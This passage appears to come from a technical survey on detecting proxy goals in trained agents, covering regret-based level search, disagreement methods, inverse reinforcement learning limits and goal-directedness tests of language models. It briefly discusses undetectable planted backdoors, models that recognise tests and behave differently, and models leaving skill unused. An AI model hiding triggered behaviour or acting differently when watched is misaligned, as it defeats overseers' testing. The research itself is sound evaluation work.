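A policy that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution, including the one it meets after training. In the example, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels, and the proxy-seeker's regret would be over 0.9, more than 90 times the tolerance.

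This argument doesn't use the proxy, so nobody has to guess it. But the adversary must be able to choose any level that the policy might later face, and must find the worst ones. If it falls short of the maximum regret by up to $\eta$, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises to $\varepsilon + \eta$. If the policy can't see the whole level, there may be no policy with zero regret everywhere, which can weaken the guarantee further.

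The argument also depends on the reward being correct on every new level. The reward is correct in CoinRun because the game rewards touching the coin wherever it lies. But suppose the reward came from a second network that had learned to recognise success from ordinary levels. If that network rewarded any arrival at the end wall, a policy that ran past a misplaced coin to the wall would have no regret, and the search would miss the levels that reveal the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

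### Regret in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two regret-based methods in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. *Prioritized level replay* samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the current policy's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels for further training. *ACCEL* also adds altered copies of the stored levels, for example with a wall removed. For comparison, they also trained policies on randomly drawn levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

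When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization if 1 per cent of training levels distinguished the true goal from the proxy, and some needed even fewer. Ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. In another task, where the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, ordinary training needed only about 1 per cent. When the share was much lower, ordinary training still achieved less in 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

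The hard part of estimating regret is finding the best possible return. One estimator used the highest return so far on the level, and the other calculated the true maximum, which is possible only in simple environments. In Keys and Chests, that calculation meant comparing 21,600 orders of collection for each level. ACCEL was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero when it used the true maximum, but it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when it used the estimated one. A policy rarely earns a high return by luck on a level with few chests, so the estimator sets the maximum too low and the level seems to have little regret.

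This weakness matters in a search for proxy goals. If a mouse always goes to the corner, its record on a level with the cheese elsewhere contains no sign that a better return was possible. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in mazes where a few levels require the agent to fetch a key and unlock a door. The usual regret estimates tend to favour levels on which the policy already does well at least some of the time, so they miss the hardest ones.

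Their alternative estimates regret from the policy's own forecasts of its return. Suppose the forecast is 0.4 at the start and rises to 0.7 after a few moves, before the policy goes wrong. If the forecasts are accurate and the game involves no chance, the policy could have achieved a return of about 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.3. Mead and colleagues report that agents trained with this estimate did better than those trained with existing estimates.

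It is less clear that the estimate would expose a proxy. Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the policy has never solved. This is meant to avoid impossible levels, but it would also discard a level on which a proxy-seeker always fails. The forecasts may also be wrong, as in CoinRun, where the critic predicted a high reward at an end wall without a coin. *PACE* (2026) argues that existing scores are either weakly related to what the policy learns from a level or noisy and computationally demanding. It bases its own score on how much a trial update changes the policy's parameters.

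The range of available levels also mattered. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, replay could not find any, and neither could ACCEL if its edits left the cheese in the corner. When the edits could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even with this training distribution. Someone therefore had to think of moving the cheese, even though they didn't have to identify the corner as a proxy.

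Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran policies on 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different square. Some policies had blind spots, squares where they failed to get the cheese although they succeeded elsewhere. A policy can therefore do well on average on new levels and still fail on particular ones.

These experiments used regret to train policies. To test a finished policy, a tester could freeze it and let the adversary search for levels with high regret. The tester would then have to watch the policy on those levels to find out whether it was pursuing another goal or had lost its skill. The search would also miss levels where walls block the cheese but not the corner, because regret is zero there, even though those levels can help identify the policy's goal.

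### Searching for disagreement

A search for disagreement can start without any reward or correct answers on the new inputs. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed one for classifiers, systems that sort inputs such as pictures into categories. Their running example is a set of training photos in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can sort these photos perfectly by animal or by background, and a photo of a cow in the desert would separate the two. The method works in four steps:

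1. Train a network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must label the training photos correctly.
2. During the same training, run the heads on unlabelled photos from the new setting and penalise them for giving related answers.
3. Rank the unlabelled photos by how much the heads disagree, and ask a person to label the top few.
4. Keep the head that agrees best with those labels.

The penalty in the second step is the mutual information between two heads' answers, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite of another head's answer would disagree every time while relying on the same feature. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on data in which a misleading feature matched the correct label in every training example. With four labels from the new setting, it did better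 than two methods that fine-tuned a network on 128 labels.

A simpler search is to train several policies separately and look for levels where they go to different places. This would have worked for the coloured lines, where policies that differed only in their random seed split between the green line and the yellow gem. It would probably have failed in CoinRun, because the policies from all ten training runs generally ran past the misplaced coin and so would have agreed on the levels that expose this fault. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, since all members of an ordinary ensemble share a bias towards simple functions. Agreement between separately trained policies is therefore weak evidence that they have the intended goal.

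Training that makes models disagree can't directly maximise the number of disagreements, so it uses a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines a related family of methods and finds that existing substitutes are inconsistent, meaning that the best possible score on the substitute need not produce the most disagreement. If a search finds no disagreement, the inputs may be unambiguous or the search may have been poor.

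Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun with ACE, their proprietary algorithm. An agent trained on ordinary levels explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. It received no reward, moved mostly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one matching "go to the right" and the other matching "get the coin".

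A person could then choose between the two functions by looking at one high-scoring image for each, a choice that takes one bit of information. With the coin function selected as its reward, the agent trained for another 100,000 time steps. It took the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard policy. A version that pursued the average of the two functions without a human choice took it in 65.42 per cent.

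Unlike the standard policy, the ACE agent had also trained on levels with misplaced coins, so some of the gain may reflect skill. But skill alone is a poor explanation for why it turned back for the coin on the level where the standard policy kept jumping against the end wall. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't check how it arrived at exactly the two hypotheses that people already had in mind.

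Both methods find goals or rules that the training data allow, but they don't show which one a particular policy has learned, so a tester would still have to run that policy on the inputs the methods find. Both also need unlabelled inputs that already include the revealing cases. Armstrong and colleagues supplied levels with misplaced coins, and the cow-and-camel method needs some photos of cows in the desert.

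### Choosing each environment after the last

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert, usually a person. If a tester treats the trained policy as the expert, the same methods can help to infer its goal. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each environment in the light of what the expert did in earlier ones. They start with a probability distribution $P$ over possible reward functions $R$ and repeat these steps:

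1. For each available environment $T$, find the policy that would lose the least on average, given the current uncertainty about the reward.
2. Choose the environment in which even this policy would lose the most.
3. Watch the expert in that environment.
4. Update the probabilities of the reward functions.

The first two steps amount to solving

$$\max_{T} \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim P}\left[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right],$$

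where $V^{*}_{R,T}$ is the best possible return under $R$ in environment $T$.

Suppose "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" are equally probable and success is worth 1 under either goal. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, one policy can satisfy both goals, so the expected loss is zero. In a maze where the mouse has time to reach only one of them, every policy fails under at least one goal, so the expected loss is at least 0.5. The method picks the second maze. It measures regret against the candidate goals, so it doesn't need the designers' reward. Unlike expected information gain, it ignores uncertainty that couldn't affect the best behaviour in any available environment.

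In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, an expert walks to the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava. Repeated demonstrations in one maze would reveal only the nearest goal square. Their method chose three different mazes in turn, and together the demonstrations revealed all three goal squares and most of the lava.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical guarantee. Their method first cycles through all the available environments until it has a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. After the first phase, the bound on the loss from acting on the estimated reward in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of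 rounds, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. Saving demonstrations matters most when a person has to give them. A trained policy can easily play thousands of simulated levels, so the advantage would be smaller unless each test used something like a physical robot.

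The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the tester doesn't have to guess the whole goal but still has to guess the features that make it up. If a tester of the coloured-line agents listed only "yellow" and "line" as features, the method could infer only some combination of the two. It could not reveal that a policy was looking for bright lines in the green picture.

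Villin and colleagues also assume that the expert acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. They show that a less competent expert adds error in proportion to its shortfall. The estimate of a trained policy's goal could therefore be misleading if the policy loses its skill in an unfamiliar environment.

### When the search comes up empty

Any of these searches can fail if the available inputs leave out the relevant feature. A search limited to CoinRun's level generator, which never moves the coin, could test millions of levels without exposing the proxy.

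One option is to vary more features, including ones that seem irrelevant. But choosing whether to change each of 20 features already gives $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations, and there are more if a feature can change in several ways. Unusual combinations are also more likely to make the policy lose its skill.

A person who trains a model can also deliberately hide a behaviour in it that only a secret pattern in the input will trigger. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who doesn't know the secret cannot feasibly find the behaviour by querying the model. An accidental proxy goal can be much easier to find, and the one in CoinRun showed up as soon as researchers moved the coin. Still, no practical search that relies only on queries can guarantee that a policy has no hidden behaviour.

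## How far does tested behaviour constrain untested behaviour?

A tester can run only finitely many tests, and what the results imply for other levels depends on what the tester assumes about the policy. If the policy acts optimally for one fixed reward and knows how every environment works, the tester can use a few well-chosen tests to predict its behaviour in any environment built from the same places. If the tester drops either assumption, the same results may leave every action possible.

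### Two kinds of ambiguity

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, usually makes both assumptions. In its basic form, it asks which rewards would make an observed policy optimal in a known environment. Write the reward as a list $R$ of $d$ numbers, one for arriving in each of $d$ states. Let $P_\pi$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, $P_a$ the same probabilities if the agent always takes action $a$, and $\gamma$ the factor by which each step shrinks later rewards. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

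$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

Each row of this condition means that, in one state, the agent would gain nothing by taking action $a$ once and then returning to its policy. Behaviour rules out only the rewards that violate at least one of these inequalities, which usually leaves infinitely many others.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. No experiment could remove the first kind, *representational* ambiguity, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes the best behaviour in any environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in this way, so they can be treated as the same.

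They also put the constant reward in this category. An agent that values all states equally may do anything, so no behaviour can refute the hypothesis that it is indifferent. Amin and Singh set this hypothesis aside. A tester who works with probabilities can still find evidence against it, because an indifferent policy should reach the cheese only at about the baseline rate.

*Experimental* ambiguity remains only because nobody has yet run the right test. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a small grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a little value on y, a square along the way. Moving the walls shows that y has some value. Another layout shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

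### Three squares and thirteen experiments

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any environment on a fixed set of $d$ states can find every state's reward to within $\varepsilon$ in $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$ experiments. Rewards are scaled so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

Suppose a mouse values a square with cheese at 1, a corner square at 0.4 and a bare floor square at 0, but the experimenter doesn't know these values. In a maze where the mouse can easily reach all three squares, it goes to the cheese and stays there. This shows that the cheese is worth at least as much to the mouse as the other two squares, but it doesn't show whether the mouse cares about the corner at all.

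The experimenter first compares the squares in pairs. The mouse stands on one square and can stay or move to the other. Three such choices rank the squares, with the cheese best and the floor worst.

To find out how much the mouse values the corner, the experimenter then puts it there and offers it a choice. The mouse can stay in the corner permanently, or it can take a gamble that moves it permanently to either the cheese or the floor. A gamble with a 50 per cent chance of cheese is worth 0.5, so a mouse that accepts it values the corner at 0.5 or less.

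| Chance of cheese | The mouse's choice | Possible value of the corner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Takes the gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 25% | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 37.5% | Stays | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 43.75% | Takes the gamble | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

Each choice halves the range, so ten gambles narrow it to less than 0.001. With the three comparisons, that makes 13 experiments. The number of experiments grows slowly with the number of states because one experiment can offer a different gamble in each state. A thousand states would take about 30 experiments by the same method.

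The experimenter can now calculate what the mouse would do in any environment made of these three squares, however they are connected, apart from near-ties. That is a strong prediction about untested behaviour, but it needs strong assumptions:

- The mouse acts optimally in every experiment, so it has to understand each gamble.
- The experimenter sees what it would do in every state, and not just the path it happens to take.
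- The reward belongs to the states, is not the same for all of them and never changes between experiments.
- The experimenter can connect the states in any way, including by chance.

A trained maze policy would probably fail the first condition, since it has never encountered a square that sends it to the cheese 43.75 per cent of the time. Amin and Singh acknowledge that the last condition is also unrealistic, so they ran simulations in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls in a 10 by 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best of many attempts to infer these values from a single maze misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average. Choosing further mazes to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible worked much better.

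Policies that act with some randomness can reveal more per environment. If a policy takes better actions more often, according to a known formula, its action frequencies show how much better one action is than another, whereas an optimal policy shows only which is best. Even so, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in one environment leaves the reward undetermined up to a "potential", an amount added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. According to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments leaves only a constant undetermined. Trained policies often give a probability for every move, so a tester can read off the frequencies, but it is harder to check whether the assumed formula describes a particular network.

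A tester may not need to remove all ambiguity about the policy's goal. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that still fit the evidence the *feasible set*, and measure how much the remaining ambiguity could harm a particular use of the inferred reward. If every reward in the set leads to the same behaviour on the levels where the policy will be used, further tests would not improve predictions of its behaviour there.

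### Goals and ways of pursuing them

The mouse's choices revealed its values only because the experimenter assumed that it chose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

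A CoinRun policy that runs past the coin to the right-hand end could therefore have any of these descriptions:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Being further right is good | Chooses the best moves for the reward |
| Being further right is bad | Chooses the worst moves for the reward |
| Nothing matters | Runs right whatever the reward is |
| The coin is good | Makes a systematic mistake whenever the coin is in an odd place |

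Testing on more levels may not help, because each of these pairs can match the policy on every level. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider the problem worse than the ambiguities Amin and Singh described.

Preferring simpler descriptions doesn't rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair of reward and planner that fits the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The description "nothing matters, and the planner always produces this policy" adds almost nothing to that minimum. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so simplicity can't separate a sensible reward from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the description people would find reasonable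 is more complicated than the odd ones, because it has to specify what counts as a mistake. All of this assumes a programming language in which such basic operations are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that infer what people want in order to help them, where inferring the exact opposite would be disastrous. Such a reversal matters less for predicting a trained policy, because a policy that likes the right-hand end and chooses well does exactly the same on every level as one that dislikes it and chooses as badly as possible. They would behave differently only if the planner changed, for example if the second policy stopped making mistakes and moved away from the right-hand end.

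The argument is a stronger objection to predictions about untested levels. A planner could pursue its goal skilfully on every tested level and act against its goal on all the others, and no test result would count against this possibility. A tester who generalises from tested levels therefore assumes that the policy pursues its goal in much the same way elsewhere. Checks on skill support this for the levels where someone has made them, but extending it to other levels remains an assumption.

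Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's goals requires *normative assumptions* about what the agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes a method that learns how a demonstrator plans by training an adjustable planner. This could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the adjustable planner was less exact than an ordinary one, which hurt results much more than learning the bias helped. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between reward and behaviour from examples whose rewards are known.

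Examples of behaviour with a known goal are easier to get for trained policies than for people, because researchers can train as many policies as they like. But knowing a policy's reward doesn't establish its goal. The original CoinRun policies earned reward only for coins, yet using them as examples of coin-seekers would teach a goal-inference method that coin-seekers run past coins. The examples would have to be policies trained on levels that already separate the candidate goals. Even then, the tester has to assume that the policy under test plans the way the example policies do.

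### Two world models that fit the same data

A false belief about the environment can also produce strange behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's planner would include it along with every other mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the environment as given. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) found no work in the field that tried to infer an agent's whole mental state, including its beliefs, from its policy alone.

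In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study beliefs separately from goals. They assume that an agent chooses the action it judges best. At first, they also assume that the observer knows the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. The observer doesn't know the agent's *world model*, its internal account of what causes what. The paper uses "belief" for anything that follows from a world model that could explain the agent's behaviour, without claiming that the system literally thinks this way.

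In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, also affects the result. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and health. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent *grounded*. Doctors want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at 1. Which treatment will it choose?

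Suppose patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The table shows which treatments make each type healthy according to two world models, first without the second drug and then with it.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Works without the drug | Works with the drug, first model | Works with the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
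| 1 | Level 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | Level 0 | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Level 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, A works for two types in five and B for three, so the AI prescribes B. The two models agree on every observed result. With the drug, the first model predicts success rates of 20 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B, while the second predicts 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. An AI with the same goal would therefore keep prescribing B if it had the first model, but switch to A if it had the second.

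### Ruling out an action

The data still place some limits on what the AI can believe. The drug doesn't change blood pressure for the 40 per cent of patients who are already at level 1. B works for all of these patients (40 per cent of all patients) and A works for half of them (20 per cent of all patients). For the other 60 per cent, the AI might believe anything about what happens once the drug has changed their blood pressure.

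In the worst case for B, the AI believes that B fails for all of that 60 per cent and A works for all of them. B's success rate minus A's is then $0.4 - (0.2 + 0.6) = -0.4$. In the worst case for A, the AI believes the reverse, and A's success rate minus B's is $0.2 - (0.4 + 0.6) = -0.8$. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI prefers.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some other action is better in every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if only one action is left. When a change fixes a variable at the value $z$, and nothing else is known about the patient, the observer can rule out action $d^*$ exactly when some other action $d$ satisfies

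$$P_d(z, \text{healthy}) - \left[P_{d^*}(z, \text{healthy}) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)\right] > 0.$$

The first term is the success already observed for $d$ at that value. The bracket adds the success observed for $d^*$ to the share of patients about whom the data contain no information. If 80 per cent of patients had usually been at level 1, and B had worked for all of them and A for a quarter, the result would be $0.8 - (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4$, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. The condition can hold only if the new situation was already common in training.

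Observing the agent in more environments can shrink the unknown share. Suppose a clinic will fix both blood pressure and diet, but only 20 per cent of patients in training happened to have both at the chosen levels. The data contain no information about the other 80 per cent. If the AI has also learned the effects of both treatments in a clinic that fixes only diet, where 60 per cent of patients have the chosen blood pressure, the unknown share falls to 40 per cent. Each environment gives a valid limit on what the AI could prefer, and the observer uses the tightest. Bellot and colleagues prove that several environments are always at least as informative as the original one alone, though an extra environment may add nothing. Unlike in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the observer here takes the agent's goal and rationality as given.

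The limits disappear if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Suppose it has the second world model and believes that, in a new hospital, only patients of types 2, 3 and 5 reach level 1. For a patient at that level, it would expect A always to work and B never to. If it instead had the first model and believed that only types 3 and 5 reach level 1, it would expect the reverse. The data rule out neither belief. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in general, if the nature of the change is completely unspecified, no amount of training behaviour lets the observer rule out any action.

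Even a little information about the change helps. If 90 per cent of patients in the new hospital are known to be at level 1, B's success rate minus A's can't be lower than about $-0.55$, although the limit in the other direction is still $-1$. Information about the AI's causal beliefs can help more. If the observer knew that the AI believed no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and health, the observer could predict that the AI would prescribe B. The AI would expect patients on the drug to do as well as those who were at level 1 anyway, and B works for all of those while A works for half.

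These bounds cover every world model that fits the data, however unlikely a network is to learn it. The AI may therefore be less likely to choose treatment A than B even when an observer can't rule out A. Bellot and colleagues list the lack of probabilities as a possible limitation of their results. They also assume unlimited data and a system without feedback loops. The bounds widen if the AI's beliefs about training are slightly wrong. Allowing an error of 0.1 in total variation distance moves them from $-0.4$ and $-0.8$ to $-0.55$ and $-0.88$.

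### When the goal is uncertain too

So far the observer has known that the AI is trying to make patients healthy. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the AI instead pursues a proxy goal, its own notion of how well a patient is doing, which usually agrees with the medical test. The observer knows only that when the test shows a healthy patient, the AI also counts the result as good with probability at least $\alpha$.

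With $\alpha = 0.9$, the AI must count at least $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ of B's results as good. It could count all of A's results as good, including those where the patient stays ill. B's value minus A's is therefore at least $0.36 - 1 = -0.64$. Similarly, A's value minus B's is at least $0.9 \times 0.2 - 1 = -0.82$. With $\alpha = 0$, both lower bounds fall to $-1$.

Utility runs from 0 to 1 here, so the difference between two treatments cannot be below $-1$. A limit of $-1$ means that the observer has learned nothing from the behaviour about how strongly the AI might prefer the other treatment, not that the AI has that preference. Similarly, $\alpha = 0$ means that the observer assumes no relation between the stand-in and health, though there may be one.

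A limit of $-0.64$ rules out the most extreme preferences for A over B, but only a limit above zero would rule out the AI choosing A. Much of the uncertainty in this example was there even when the observer knew exactly what the AI wanted, since the limits were already $-0.4$ and $-0.8$.

Closer agreement with the test would not fully restore the earlier limits. Even at $\alpha = 1$, the first limit would be $-0.6$ instead of $-0.4$, because the assumption covers only healthy patients. An AI could count every healthy result as good and still value something else in patients who stay ill.

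### Holding the goal or the belief fixed

If the AI prescribes A to patients who take the second drug, it may be pursuing something other than health, or it may be pursuing health with the second world model. To find out which, a tester needs inputs on which either the goal or the world model can't vary.

| Patients | What the AI knows about them | What a choice of A would suggest |
|---|---|---|
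| At level 1 without the drug | B works for all of them, A for half | A goal other than health |
| On the drug, no results yet | Nothing certain about most of them | A different goal or a different belief |
| On the drug, after the AI has learned that B works better | B works better | A goal other than health |

The AI already knows how patients in the first group respond, so testing it on them holds that belief fixed. But it met such patients in training, where a proxy goal may have led to the same choices as the intended one. Changing the input more can separate the two goals, but the observer then knows less about what the AI believes. The third group avoids this problem by letting the AI learn what the treatments do in the new situation, without rewarding it for choosing any of them, before it makes its choice. This works only if the AI can use the new results to update its beliefs, which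 a policy that has stopped learning may be unable to do.

A tester can also hold the goal fixed and use behaviour to study beliefs. Rawat and Rust discuss tennis servers, whose reward is known because they are trying to win, so their choices of serve can reveal what they believe about their chances. Most studies instead assume that beliefs match how the environment works, and infer the reward.

Some methods infer an agent's goal and beliefs together. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) describes one that uses the agent's actions to calculate a probability for every combination of goal and initial belief. To keep this manageable, it considers only a limited set of beliefs, such as how likely a key is to be in each of several boxes. It also needs a model of how goals and beliefs lead to actions. Like the earlier calculations of expected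 information, it can't identify a goal or belief that nobody listed.

The CoinRun results are open to the same doubt. A policy that runs past a coin on a ledge may be trying to get to the right-hand end. Or it may want the reward from coins but have learned that only coins by the end wall give any, a belief that nothing in training contradicted. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until the policy gets evidence about other coins.

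One could give it that evidence by changing the game so that a coin doesn't end the level. The policy would first hit an unavoidable coin and receive the reward, then come to a second coin on a ledge. If it climbed to the second coin after the first gave a reward, but ran past when the first gave none, a false belief would be the better explanation. If it ran past in both cases, the result would be harder to interpret. The policies Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory and did not receive the reward as an input, so they could not have used the evidence whatever their goal was. The test would need a policy that had already learned, in other levels, to change its route after finding out what is rewarded.

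## Do the same tests work on language models?

Unlike the CoinRun policies, a language model can use evidence about which coins give a reward, which makes it easier to test in this respect. Its next input includes everything it has read and written so far in the episode, so a tester can tell it that the second coin is worthless, or let it find out, and see whether its choices change.

Language models are harder to test in other respects. It is difficult to change only one thing in a text prompt. A tester can move the cheese in a maze without moving the walls, but telling a model that a newer model will replace it changes what is at stake and also makes the scenario more dramatic and perhaps less believable. The training data are also too large and varied to list, so a tester often can't tell whether a prompt is a small change to something in the data or something quite new.

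The prompt also supplies a goal. A maze policy carries the same tendencies into every maze, whereas a language model may have to stack blocks in one episode and solve equations in the next. The model still has tendencies from training, such as keeping its answers short, which may conflict with the goal in the prompt. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

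### Skill that a model leaves unused

A model that does badly at the task in its prompt may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its skill:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{S - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{skill}} - S_{\text{random}}}.$$

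Here $S$ is the model's average score, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from random actions, and $S_{\text{skill}}$ is the best average score that any policy with the same relevant skills could reach. A value of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and a value of 1 means it makes full use of its skills. A model with weak skills can therefore have a value of 1 on a task it does not solve perfectly.

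The hard part is estimating the best score the model's skills allow. In one task, the model has up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to measure a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that makes the same errors and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

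In an invented example, towers made from two randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated agent's towers average 17.2 and the model's average 16.1. The model beats the random average by 1.1 centimetres and the agent beats it by 2.2, so the model's goal-directedness is $1.1/2.2 = 0.5$.

The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then continued without taking more. The longer text of the larger task did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, but it still performed far below what its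 skills allowed.

This measures skill more finely than the maze and CoinRun tests did, where a policy mostly counted as capable if it didn't die or get stuck. It depends on the model performing as well as it can on the separate task used to measure its skill. If the model underperforms there too, the estimate of its skill is too low and its goal-directedness looks too high.

A low score also doesn't show what the model was pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. Such a model might stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity. A tester could check this by adding a single command that returns the average of ten measurements. A model that was avoiding long outputs should use the command, while one that assigned no value to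 further measurements should not.

### Wrong moves and wrong maps

A model may also use its skill fully and still make a wrong move because it has misread the situation. Arghal and colleagues looked for such misreadings in the grid experiments where GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a useless key.

The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from no inner walls to a full maze. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Mirroring a grid, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it, or swapping the start and the goal preserves its difficulty, and none of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

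This is roughly the mirrored course that CoinRun still lacks, but it may be a weak test here. If the goals in the original grids already lay in all directions, a model that tends to go right would do better on some mirrored grids and worse on others, so its average score would hardly change. Looking separately at grids with the goal on the left would be more informative.

To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to predict information from a network's activations. Their probe took the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. They repeated this for every square to build a map of the grid. The better of two kinds of probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It labelled several squares around the goal as the goal and identified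 walls poorly, but the square it rated most likely to hold the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even in the largest grids.

They could then judge each move twice, once by the real grid and once by the decoded map. For example, if the goal is straight ahead but the map puts it one square to the left, a move to the left is wrong on the grid but sensible on the map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The share was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in full mazes. A test that used only the real grid would treat all these moves as evidence that the model was not pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the failures came from an inaccurate map.

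This is a promising way round the problem that an odd choice may come from a false belief as easily as from a different goal. The evidence that the model acts on this particular map is weaker, for several reasons:

- The model's moves usually matched the real grid somewhat better than the decoded map. In the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent were right on the real grid and 90.1 per cent on the map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single most likely square for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the map matched more moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates also give a move more chances to count as right.
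- The map came from activations recorded before the model wrote out its reasoning. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe predicted the next move better than before (66.5 per cent, up from 41.5). The model may have changed its map along the way.
- Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes read them, did not change the model's choices. Replacing them in all layers at once did, but only at the part of the text that describes the grid or just before the answer. In the mouse maze, by contrast, changing one channel often sent the mouse to a new place.

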